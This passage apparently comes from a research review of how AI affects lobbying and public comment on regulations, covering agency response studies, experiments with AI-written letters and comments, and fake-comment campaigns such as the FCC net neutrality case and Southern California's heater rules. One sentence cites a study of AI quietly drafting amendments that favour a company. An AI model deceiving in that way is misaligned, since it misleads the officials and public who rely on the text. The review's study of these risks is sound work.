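An agency can discuss a comment at length and still leave the rule unchanged. In *Hearing, not heeding*, Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will hold up in court while remaining free to decide as they like.

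The agreement rates in DOCKET are similar. Agencies fully or partly agreed with 36 percent of the comments they responded to, by Spangher and colleagues' count. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for changes of substance. Agencies gave the most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation, but rarely changed their policy because of those comments.

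In DOCKET, industry comments are mostly about costs and other economic effects, and law firms' comments are mostly about legal authority. Agencies have to address both subjects, so these groups should receive many replies. Counting replies as influence would therefore overstate how much these groups changed rules, and make the claim that business dominates rulemaking look stronger than it is.

Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read comments by firms and interest groups on major financial rules and found that the vast majority provided information, while very few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Good information seems to help. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the Securities and Exchange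 Commission, which regulates financial markets, responded more to better comments from members of Congress, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others. However, Kinnard measured responses by citations, and Love found that agencies often cite a comment without changing the rule.

Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 comments in 40 federal proceedings related to AI and found that comments from businesses cited less evidence than other comments of the same length. Comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Such a count may leave out a firm's own unpublished measurements, which can be the most useful evidence it has to offer.

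### How much of a proposal survives

If agencies rewrite most of what they propose, commenters have more opportunity to influence the final rule. Estimates of how much agencies rewrite vary widely. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32 percent of proposed obligations survived. DOCKET's survival rate is 57 percent, and Fan and Yao's data imply about 98 percent for the EPA.

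| Study | Survives in some form | Missing from the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 32% | 68%, including heavily rewritten obligations |
| Spangher and colleagues | 57% (49% unchanged, 8% modified) | 43% |
| Fan and Yao | 98% (48% unchanged, 50% revised) | 2% |

Most of the difference probably comes from how each study matches obligations in the proposal to those in the final rule. Leahey's program splits a sentence into who must act, the verb that makes it binding, the action and its object, then looks for a similar structure in the final rule. Suppose the proposal says "The operator must inspect the equipment" and the final rule says "Equipment inspections are the operator's responsibility." Leahey's program would probably count the first sentence as removed and the second as new. DOCKET's models compare meaning, so they would be more likely to match the two. Leahey acknowledges that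 the 32 percent measures whether a sentence's structure survives, not its meaning.

DOCKET also counts modified provisions as survivors, but this explains at most 8 points of the 25-point gap between the two rates. DOCKET's provisions include conditions and exceptions as well as duties, and it covers far more rules. The mix of agencies probably matters too, since Leahey found a survival rate of 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department. Fan and Yao count a much looser resemblance as a match, so they match nearly every proposed obligation to something in the final rule.

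Leahey concludes that the comment process filters obligations more than it edits them, because agencies removed more than six times as many as they modified. DOCKET shows a similar ratio. But in Fan and Yao's data, the EPA revised about thirty obligations for each one it dropped. It is hard to know whether agencies mostly delete or edit obligations until researchers agree on when two sentences express the same rule. None of these rates shows who caused the changes.

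### Influence before the proposal

All these studies start with the published proposal, so they miss any influence that came before it. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers persuade the EPA to propose a loose leaf-blower limit before anyone else knows a rule is coming. The firm then files a short comment in support, and the limit stays the same. In the data, the firm appears to have changed nothing, while a neighbor who gets the EPA to clarify one definition appears more influential. If the firm had talked the agency out of proposing a rule at all, there would be no proposal to study.

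Holm and Goodwin cite research that documents extensive influence by organized groups both before and during the formal comment stage. Fan and Yao warn that their method misses private meetings with officials and lobbying before a proposal or during White House review. Agencies may also act in anticipation of pressure. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes research by Rachel Augustine Potter, who found that agencies facing pressure from interest groups strategically propose complicated rules and set short comment periods.

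Studies of comments therefore can't establish how much influence business has overall. They may understate it if firms mostly get what they want early. They could overstate it if an agency makes its proposal stricter than the rule it intends, to leave room for concessions.

Some governments have recently reduced public consultation. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) reports that in 2025 the European Commission skipped its usual 12-week online consultation for some packages of proposed laws. It also held targeted online meetings, where most attendees were interest groups. In the United States, the federal health department ended a decades-old practice of voluntarily seeking comments on rules about grants and benefits. If more decisions move to invited meetings, published comments will reveal less about who shaped those decisions.

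### What more AI-written comments could change

Agencies do not decide rules by counting comments, so more comments making similar points would probably change little by themselves. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both had to answer public comments in earlier federal jobs, warn in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that high totals can hide the few comments with useful information. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work that found little measurable influence from mass comment campaigns. A campaign could still matter indirectly, by getting elected officials to pressure the agency. *Policy Influence*, a study of such campaigns, examines this route among others. Yackee and Yackee's result on the volume of business comments does not contradict the finding that mass campaigns have little direct influence, since twenty companies with separate technical objections give an agency more information than 20,000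 copies of a letter.

AI could make more of a difference by helping people write specific comments. In DOCKET, half of the provisions that drew comments drew only one or two, and Fan and Yao found no comments on most of the EPA obligations they studied. A neighbor could ask an AI to find the sentence in the leaf-blower proposal that matters most to her, which might be one saying that the EPA plans to measure exhaust only while the engine is idling. If she submits readings from a blower at full power, hers may be the only comment on that sentence. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals in DOCKET was already technical, so this would extend what some people do without much help.

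The manufacturer could use the same AI to object to every obligation in the proposal. The EPA would have to answer each significant objection, but if Love is right, it would answer many of them without changing the rule. Answering them would also delay the rule, which the manufacturer might want.

The neighbor also still needs the exhaust readings. Spangher and colleagues found that AI-written comments sounded much like real ones but tended to lack specific evidence and personal experience, which a person can add. She would do better with allies, too. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of diverse organizations, according to the Niskanen Center.

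More AI-written comments would also make influence harder to measure. If a thousand comments each propose a different deadline for replacing old leaf blowers, one will probably match the deadline the EPA chooses, whether or not anyone at the agency read that comment.

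## Controlled tests of AI at lobbying tasks

Some effects of AI are easier to measure in experiments than in public records, because researchers know which texts AI wrote and can compare them with texts people wrote.

### Finding bills and writing to their sponsors

Nay ran an early test in January 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5. The model read the title and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its own business, and had to decide whether the bill might affect the company. It was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases. But most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, so always answering "no" would have scored 70.9 percent, only about 20 fewer correct answers. The model's immediate predecessor scored 52.2 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the roughly 140 relevant cases the model found, which would matter most to a lobbyist.

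When the model classified a bill as relevant, it drafted a letter to the sponsor on the company's behalf. Nay's sample letter, written for the drug company Alkermes, served the client poorly. The bill would have required Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices with manufacturers. The letter supported the negotiations and suggested giving companies more incentives to take part.

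Nay pointed out that the prompt had asked for changes to the bill rather than opposition to it, but he conceded that these were the wrong changes for this company. He then told the model that companies generally dislike regulation and want profits, and that it should present its proposals as serving broader purposes. The next letter still praised the bill's goal, but it asked Medicare to consider what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing, a change that could keep prices higher. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade anyone.

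Other researchers have since built on this work. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes Nay's task of matching bills to companies. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) tested how well AI could draft amendments that quietly favor a company. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what lobbyists can do with AI today. Nay's expectation that companies would get better results by adding their own internal data is more likely to still hold.

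### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University emailed state legislators letters written by students and by AI, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote more, using these as examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, who each got roughly five, some by students and some by AI. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, they first called about 30 offices to ask how much email the offices received, so that the letters would not look like spam.

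Legislators replied to the AI letters almost as often as to the students' letters, with an overall difference of about 2 percentage points. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. The AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though chance could explain that. Their reply rate was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes that today's models rarely make, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who called herself a single father.

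The experiment shows that AI could pass as a constituent well enough to get a reply. It doesn't show that AI changed any votes, since an office can send the same polite paragraph to everyone who writes about guns. It also doesn't show how AI would do against professional lobbyists, because it compared AI only with students.

Kreps and Kriner worry that AI-written letters will make all mail less informative. Legislators have treated a letter as a sign that someone cares, partly because writing one takes effort. If they start to ignore mail and rely on polls and town meetings instead, a neighbor's own letter about leaf blowers will count for less, while a leaf blower manufacturer's lobbyist could still call the office.

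### Better comments without better understanding

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write a mock comment on a policy proposal and let some of them use AI. Those with AI found the writing easier, whatever their education, but did not report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. In a second test, reviewers gave higher quality ratings to the comments written with AI, and the improvement was not concentrated in any educational group.

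If everyone improves equally, the gap between more and less educated writers stays the same. Arsenault and Kreps think the improvement could still help less educated people more, by making their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. Suppose officials ignore comments that would score below 6 out of 10. One extra point would get a comment at 5.5 considered, while one at 8 would have been considered anyway.

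This is plausible, but a well-written comment may still not raise a significant point that the agency has to answer.

Better writing without better understanding is a problem if people submit whatever the AI gives them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions. AI then wrote a paragraph for them, sometimes based only on a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers asked people to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but people edited it only 23 percent of the time, and usually made small changes. Many may have been happy with the text, but a neighbor who doesn't understand the exhaust rule is unlikely to notice that the AI has written a request for the wrong change.

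### How AI's feedback compares with real comments

Spangher and colleagues used their collection of rules and comments to build DOCKETBench, which tests what changes AI models suggest to proposed rules when given little guidance. It covers 558 federal rulemakings and about 43,000 distinct claims by real commenters. Each model read a proposed rule and suggested changes. A second model then compared the first model's claims with the commenters' claims.

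Suppose the EPA proposes to measure leaf-blower exhaust while the engine is idling, and a neighbor wants it measured at full power. A claim in the model's output that the EPA should measure at full power counts as the same as hers. A claim in favor of the idling test counts as opposing. A request that the EPA define "idling" is on the same topic but makes a different point, so it does not count as a match.

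The first score is the share of the model's claims that at least one commenter also made. Among claims about the same point, the agreement score is the share on which the model and the commenter took the same side.

| Model | Model's claims that commenters also made | Commenters' claims that the model also made | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | Government (68%) | Labor unions (38%) |
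| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | Government (65%) | Labor unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | Industry (68%) | Labor unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | Government (47%) | Labor unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | Government (68%) | Expert organizations (40%) |

A match rate of 18 to 30 percent does not mean that the other claims were wrong. More than half of the models' claims made a new point on a topic that commenters had raised, and some of those points may have been good. The models also spread their claims over nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on the parts they cared about.

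The differences in what the models argued are more informative. About 60 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's. It opposed a proposal outright in 5 percent of its claims, and people did so in 30 percent. Safety was the subject of three-quarters of labor unions' claims but only 6 percent of the models'. Spangher and colleagues think the models sided with government and industry partly because those groups also argue about procedure and cost.

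Other commenters disagreed with labor unions fairly often too. Spangher and colleagues write that people agreed less with unions than with any other group. Their main table puts advocacy groups lowest, perhaps because it leaves out groups with few comparisons. The gap between the groups a model agreed with most and least was 30 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 7 for GPT-5. Newer models may show little of this bias, or a different one.

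Spangher and colleagues had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labor union and a company. This raised the share of its claims that matched those of real commenters by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of the real commenters' claims, but mainly because most models wrote three to six times as many claims. A model writing as a union took different positions but still argued mostly about procedure and cost. It had no information about what the union's members had experienced.

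Giving the models information worked somewhat better. When GPT-5 received facts, studies and legal citations from people's comments on other rules, its match rate rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, although it covered fewer of the commenters' claims. GPT-5-mini improved by less than two points. Spangher and colleagues also suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule makes a model write like the lawyers and agency staff who produce such documents, but they did not test this.

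If missing information is the main problem, AI will be most helpful to those who have information to give it. The manufacturer can supply its burn tests, its costs and the exact limit it wants, much as Nay had to explain what a drug company would want. A union with good injury records could do the same. A neighbor who only asks how the rule should change would probably get a competent comment about procedure.

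These scores depend on an AI judge, which agreed with a human on 87 percent of 52 pairs. GPT-5 also ran on a setting that limited its reasoning. A lobbyist would use a newer model, give it more time and revise what it wrote.

### Drafting laws

Tests of AI at drafting legislation are less developed. *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (George Mason University, 2026) describes a trial in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze a bill that would overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. They had the models study past reforms, predict legal challenges and draft notes. The university calls the results promising, but they concern only one bill.

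*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on writing the official justifications for 15 changes to Romanian law. Each model wrote each justification five times. The researchers compared the results with the real justifications, using an AI judge and measures such as whether both cited the same articles. This measures how well AI can reproduce a government's reasoning. A model could score well by repeating a weak justification, and the test doesn't show whether members of parliament would find what the models wrote convincing.

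Drafters also have to find out what the sponsor has not yet decided. In *Loophole* (2025), a journal for legislative drafters, Roy Lee rated several AI systems on how well they identified the policy questions to settle before drafting begins. That skill may matter more now that AI can produce a bill in minutes. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes AI-written bills reaching the office that drafts legislation for the US House. The House's tax committee used to work out policy before it had legislative text, but in the mid-1990s it began to require text first. A lobbyist's AI draft could therefore contain policy choices that the sponsor never considered.

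Governments are also testing AI for their own drafting. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* reports that New Zealand's drafting office spent six months on five prototypes with five companies, including Catalyst. One tool helps staff write plain-language notes on new laws, and a person always reviews the result. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* reports that the tool relied on machine-readable laws and on dividing the work into small tasks. The office put off deciding how good the notes must be until a later evaluation.

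Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project to summarize committee amendments, according to *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* in Tech Policy Press. Researchers could test such a tool as a defense against microlegislation by adding small changes that favor one company and checking whether the summaries mention them.

### Persuading voters and persuading officials

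Researchers have tested AI persuasion much more thoroughly on the public. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Short messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In its first study, however, the AI talked with participants while the human advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video, so some of the AI's advantage may come from the format.

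Participants in persuasion studies have agreed to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separated receiving a message from accepting it. Counting both steps, they estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. For lobbyists, getting a senator's aide to pay attention may be harder than persuading them, because aides have little time and many people to hear from.

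Officials may also respond differently from voters. In an experiment by Anne Rasmussen and Simon Otjes, which did not involve AI, politicians were much more likely to follow public opinion than to follow interest groups. But they were more willing to follow groups that shared their ideology, according to King's College London's *Lobby groups not as impactful as public opinion*. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mostly help allies. The experiment also suggests that AI could help an interest group more by faking public support than by improving the group's arguments.

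Field experiments can test messages on officials directly. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes one in which researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They varied whether the email offered a story, expert information or background on the organization. The same design could compare a lobbyist's briefing with one written by AI.

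### The untested steps between text and law

No experiment has yet shown that AI-written text changed an official's vote, an amendment or a final rule. Kreps and Kriner came closest to real lawmaking, but they measured only replies. Arsenault and Kreps collected only quality ratings. DOCKETBench compares AI's claims with people's claims but doesn't test whether an agency would accept either.

Experiments have also not compared what AI adds for a company's lobbyists with what it adds for a neighborhood group. Arsenault and Kreps compared people with different levels of education, but this is a poor substitute because lobbyists also have contacts, money and inside information. So the tests can't show whether making writing easier narrows or widens the gap between companies and neighborhood groups. They also leave out trust built over years and AI help that continues through months of negotiation.

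AI may increasingly read public comments as well as write them. *When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* reports that at least ten federal agencies use language models to analyze public comments, and warns that the government certifies these systems for security but not fairness. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether AI summaries treat commenters equally. If they don't, lobbyists could learn to write comments that the AI summarizes more favorably, and officials might never see points made by ordinary citizens.

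In *The Role of AI in Lobbying*, Rødland, Barton and Rasmussen plan to use surveys and records of ministers' meetings to study whether interest groups that use AI get more access than similar groups that don't. The study would cover one of the missing steps, in up to ten countries. But groups that adopt AI early may also be better run or better connected, and a meeting does not show that the minister changed anything.

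Researchers could go further with a randomized trial that gives good AI tools and training to a random half of several hundred small associations. They would then count how many of the associations' written requests appear in amendments and final rules, as McKay did for the health bill. The trial would need many groups because most requests fail with or without AI. To learn which changes became law, researchers would have to run it for years.

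## Reported cases of automated and faked public comments

Outsiders rarely know who wrote the text of a comment campaign, who paid for it, or whether the people named on it agreed to send it. Investigators have answered these questions most fully for a 2017 campaign, before AI could write a convincing letter.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021).

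Almost half of the fakes came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. According to Common Dreams (2021), a progressive news site, the campaign cost $4.2 million and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to sign up supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all of these companies made up the consumers' responses, and they produced 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repeal, or about 50 cents per comment.

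Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal. The Daily Beast reports that one 19-year-old college student submitted about 7.7 million of these using automated software and invented identities.

The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Six lead generators that had supplied fake comments reached settlements. Three agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, and the other three later agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The companies that funded the campaign were not part of these settlements.

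The FCC repealed the rules. It had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and federal agencies don't decide by counting comments, so the fake comments probably did not cause it. The attorney general's report says only that many of them gave the repeal "cover".

Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that the scheme was discovered because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce much more convincing comments in bulk. Producing millions of comments was already cheap in 2017. AI adds variety, which makes a campaign harder to detect because a million differently worded letters are much harder to recognize as one campaign than a million copies.

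### The Southern California heater rules

The case that has drawn the most attention since then concerns gas heaters. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to cut pollution from home furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent of manufacturers' heater sales in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The district's staff had spent nearly two years on the rules and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

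Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, mostly by email. Items on the board's agenda usually draw fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", in an investigation that also appeared in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

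Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm. Its clients include Sempra, whose gas utility, SoCalGas, publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost. In a sponsored article in a trade magazine, he said the platform had "made the ultimate difference".

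The district's staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The three denials show that something went wrong, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 comments were unauthorized. Even if the five were a random sample, the share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, because someone who learns of a letter they never wrote has more reason to reply.

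Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* also reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several other messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. A platform that sends email for its users could do this with their permission, so the shared address is weaker evidence of fraud than the denials.

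It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told both news organizations that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, the emails could have come from one in every 25 of those people, which is possible without AI. But CiviClick has an obvious interest in denying that it used AI, and nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) nevertheless calls all of the comments "AI-generated".

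CiviClick may not have been the only company sending comments in bulk. Groups that supported the rules built a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, from the district's records. They attribute most of the comments in it to outside political firms, mainly CiviClick and Swing Strategies of Sacramento.

The campaign's effect on the vote is harder to judge. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. The board's elected and appointed officials can respond to apparent public opinion much as legislators do, whereas a federal agency has to justify its rule from the record.

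But the board might well have rejected the rules even without the emails from CiviClick, because it was under plenty of other pressure. The local U.S. attorney had threatened to go to court over any penalty on gas appliances. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules worried about cost. The district's published list includes letters from heater manufacturers, cities and chambers of commerce.

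In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Twenty-two state and local officials joined the request in March. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun as of mid-March.

### Other disputed campaigns

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a watchdog group obtained 85 emails sent to members of the regional air board through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. According to the Sierra Club (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent. One of those people said, "This was forged." This evidence is stronger than the five replies in Southern California, but it also doesn't show who or what wrote the emails.

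In North Carolina, CiviClick sent mass emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to the apparent senders, believing they were constituents, and learned that these people had not sent the messages.

In Ohio, opponents of a large solar farm filed dozens of suspicious comments with the state's Power Siting Board. Reporters looked up the names on 34 of them and could match only one to a person in the stated town, and their email to that person bounced (WYSU, 2026). The board still denied the permit. *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* (Kowalski) reports that the board acknowledged the concerns about fake comments but found substantial opposition without them. The board relied heavily on local governments, including a township that had turned against the project after one trustee changed his mind. The developer, which has a stake in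 the project, found that nearly half of the comments from nearby towns favored it after removing duplicates and comments from people it could not verify.

The comments in a recent federal case could also have been produced without AI. In 2026 the Labor Department proposed a rule to help 401(k) retirement plans invest in assets such as private equity. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favor and found five templates whose text did not vary. Some comments bore the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to contact dozens of the supposed senders and found five cases in which they or their relatives denied sending anything. More than two dozen investment firms and groups that supported the rule said they had no information about who was behind the comments.

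The organized comments did not make the rule look popular, because more than 30,000 others opposed it. But Gibson Dunn's *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026) counted 222 comments of at least 500 words, of which 121 supported the rule and 101 opposed it. The law firm calls this 55 percent a "pronounced majority", which overstates it. If the department reads comments for their arguments, these 222 probably matter more than the other 40,000.

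### How common AI-written comments are

News reports concentrate on suspicious campaigns, so they can't show how often people use AI in ordinary comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and satellites, through an AI detector called Pangram. It rated 131 of them, or 91 percent, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some sign of AI. (The institute had the AI model Claude write the post about these results.)

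One of the mixed comments came from the satellite operator Embratel TVSAT. Pangram rated the opening sections, such as those on the company's foreign ownership, as almost entirely human. Later sections on standard topics, such as the spacing of satellites, scored above 50 percent for AI. The company's lawyers may have written the parts that needed their knowledge and left the routine ones to AI. Formulaic legal prose might also get higher AI scores even when people write it, which would make some of those scores too high.

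Fake comments are most likely in proceedings that attract mass comment campaigns, and neither proceeding in the sample did. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups wrote most of the 144 comments. The detector can also miss AI text, especially if someone has edited it. So 91 percent is a reasonable estimate for professional comments in two technical proceedings, but it provides almost no evidence about the emails in Southern California.

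AI text is more common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 29.5 percent of pages on .com sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Professional commenters may be slower to use AI than website owners, or more careful to rewrite its output, but the two studies cover different dates and kinds of writing, so the gap is only suggestive.

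Spangher and colleagues reject the common belief that low-quality input swamps comment periods. In their collection of federal comments, people addressed specific provisions and brought specialized knowledge about a third of the time. But they counted near-identical form letters as one comment, which removes most of the volume that people complain about. They also did not measure how many comments AI had written. Their finding is more reassuring for an agency that can group duplicates than for a local board whose members receive 20,000 emails.

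### A comment count that anyone could change

Until September 2026, anyone could add hundreds of thousands of comments to a federal proposal's official count without writing any. On regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use for comments, a person who attached a file could report that it represented any number of people up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

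News outlets reported the false totals. They wrote that 500,000 people had commented on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants, but the site had posted about 165,000 comments.

Marcum and Haddad disclosed the flaw in July. Using archived copies of the website's code, they found that the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. Six days later, the agency rewrote the label to explain that the count includes unpublished comments, but it did not correct the old totals.

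To see whether others had used the flaw, Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number posted for 300 randomly chosen proposals. The two numbers were close for all but a few proposals. The table shows some of the largest gaps they found in the sample and elsewhere.

| Proposal | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management proposal | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's test |
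| White House changes to grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated count |
| Safety directive for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated count |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The EPA posts one copy of each form letter |

They can't prove that someone inflated the Airbus figure, but it seems very unlikely that 650,000 people commented on the maintenance of one aircraft model. The EPA's gap has an innocent explanation, and its comment period ended after the repair. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove fraud.

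Posted comments give a more reliable picture, and they have increased too. Marcum and Paine found that rulemaking proposals on the site drew an average of about 46,000 posted comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The growth came from very large responses to a small number of proposals, which became more common, rather than from agencies opening more proposals. The sixfold growth between the first two periods came before modern AI. The last period includes years before and after ChatGPT, so its average can't show how much AI contributed to the much larger absolute rise that followed.

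### Grouping, screening and identity checks

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* is a 2021 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. The three kinds of comment in its title are separate problems, though one campaign can involve all three. If 40,000 people who dislike leaf blowers knowingly sign the same letter, their comments are mass comments but not fraudulent. If one of them asks AI to turn her exhaust readings into a clear comment, a computer generates the text, but she deceives nobody. The retirement comments submitted in dead people's names were fraudulent, but a person could have written all five templates.

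An automated service can also send genuine opinions in bulk. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that automatically files a resident's objection against every housing project under review. The resident is real and consents, but has probably not looked at most of the projects.

Grouping duplicates deals with the first problem with few drawbacks. When the EPA posts one letter in place of thousands of identical ones, its staff need to read and answer the argument only once. AI can reword letters so that a program looking for matching words misses them, but an agency can use AI to group comments by the point they make. Twenty thousand reworded letters about the price of a furnace would then count as one objection. However, the agency could overlook an unusual comment within a group, such as a form letter to which someone has added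 a paragraph about their own furnace.

Screening out AI text would be less useful, though some agencies are considering systems to do it, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*. A detector would flag the neighbor's honest, AI-assisted comment about exhaust and pass a human-written template submitted under a dead man's name. It would also flag some human-written comments by mistake. In Shah and Levy's study of lawsuits, a detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 50 of 40,000 human-written comments.

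SB 1159, a California bill that State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, has a similar weakness. It would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, and it specifies that an AI system is not a "member of the public". Like Kreps and Kriner, Cabaldon worries that comments will no longer show officials how much people care once writing them takes no effort. But if CiviClick's denial is true, the bill would not have affected the emails that prompted it. A rule against using someone's name without permission would have covered the three people who said they never wrote, whether or not AI was involved.

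Identity checks address that problem more directly. South Coast AQMD is considering a secure website for comments and a requirement that every commenter prove they are human. Even if the right to petition permits such checks, people may stay silent if they fear that their personal data will leak, as Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, points out. She suggests asking only for a ZIP code. Residents can easily provide one, but the requirement would barely slow a campaign that already has a database of names and addresses.

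Asking people to confirm their comments by email requires less information from them but would lose many genuine comments. If the district had counted only confirmed comments, it would have kept two of the 172 it checked. Some of the 167 people who never replied had probably sent a comment but missed the email or thought it was a scam. Companies and trade associations have staff to answer such emails, so a confirmation rule would mostly remove comments from individuals.

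An agency could instead contact a random sample of commenters by phone, letter and email, and keep trying until most of them answer. This would burden only a few people and could show whether a campaign had forged 5 percent of its names or 60 percent. It would take staff time, but much less than checking everyone. The Administrative Conference has since returned to the subject, and in October 2026 it requested public input on how agencies process comments.

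## How AI companies have influenced the rules for AI

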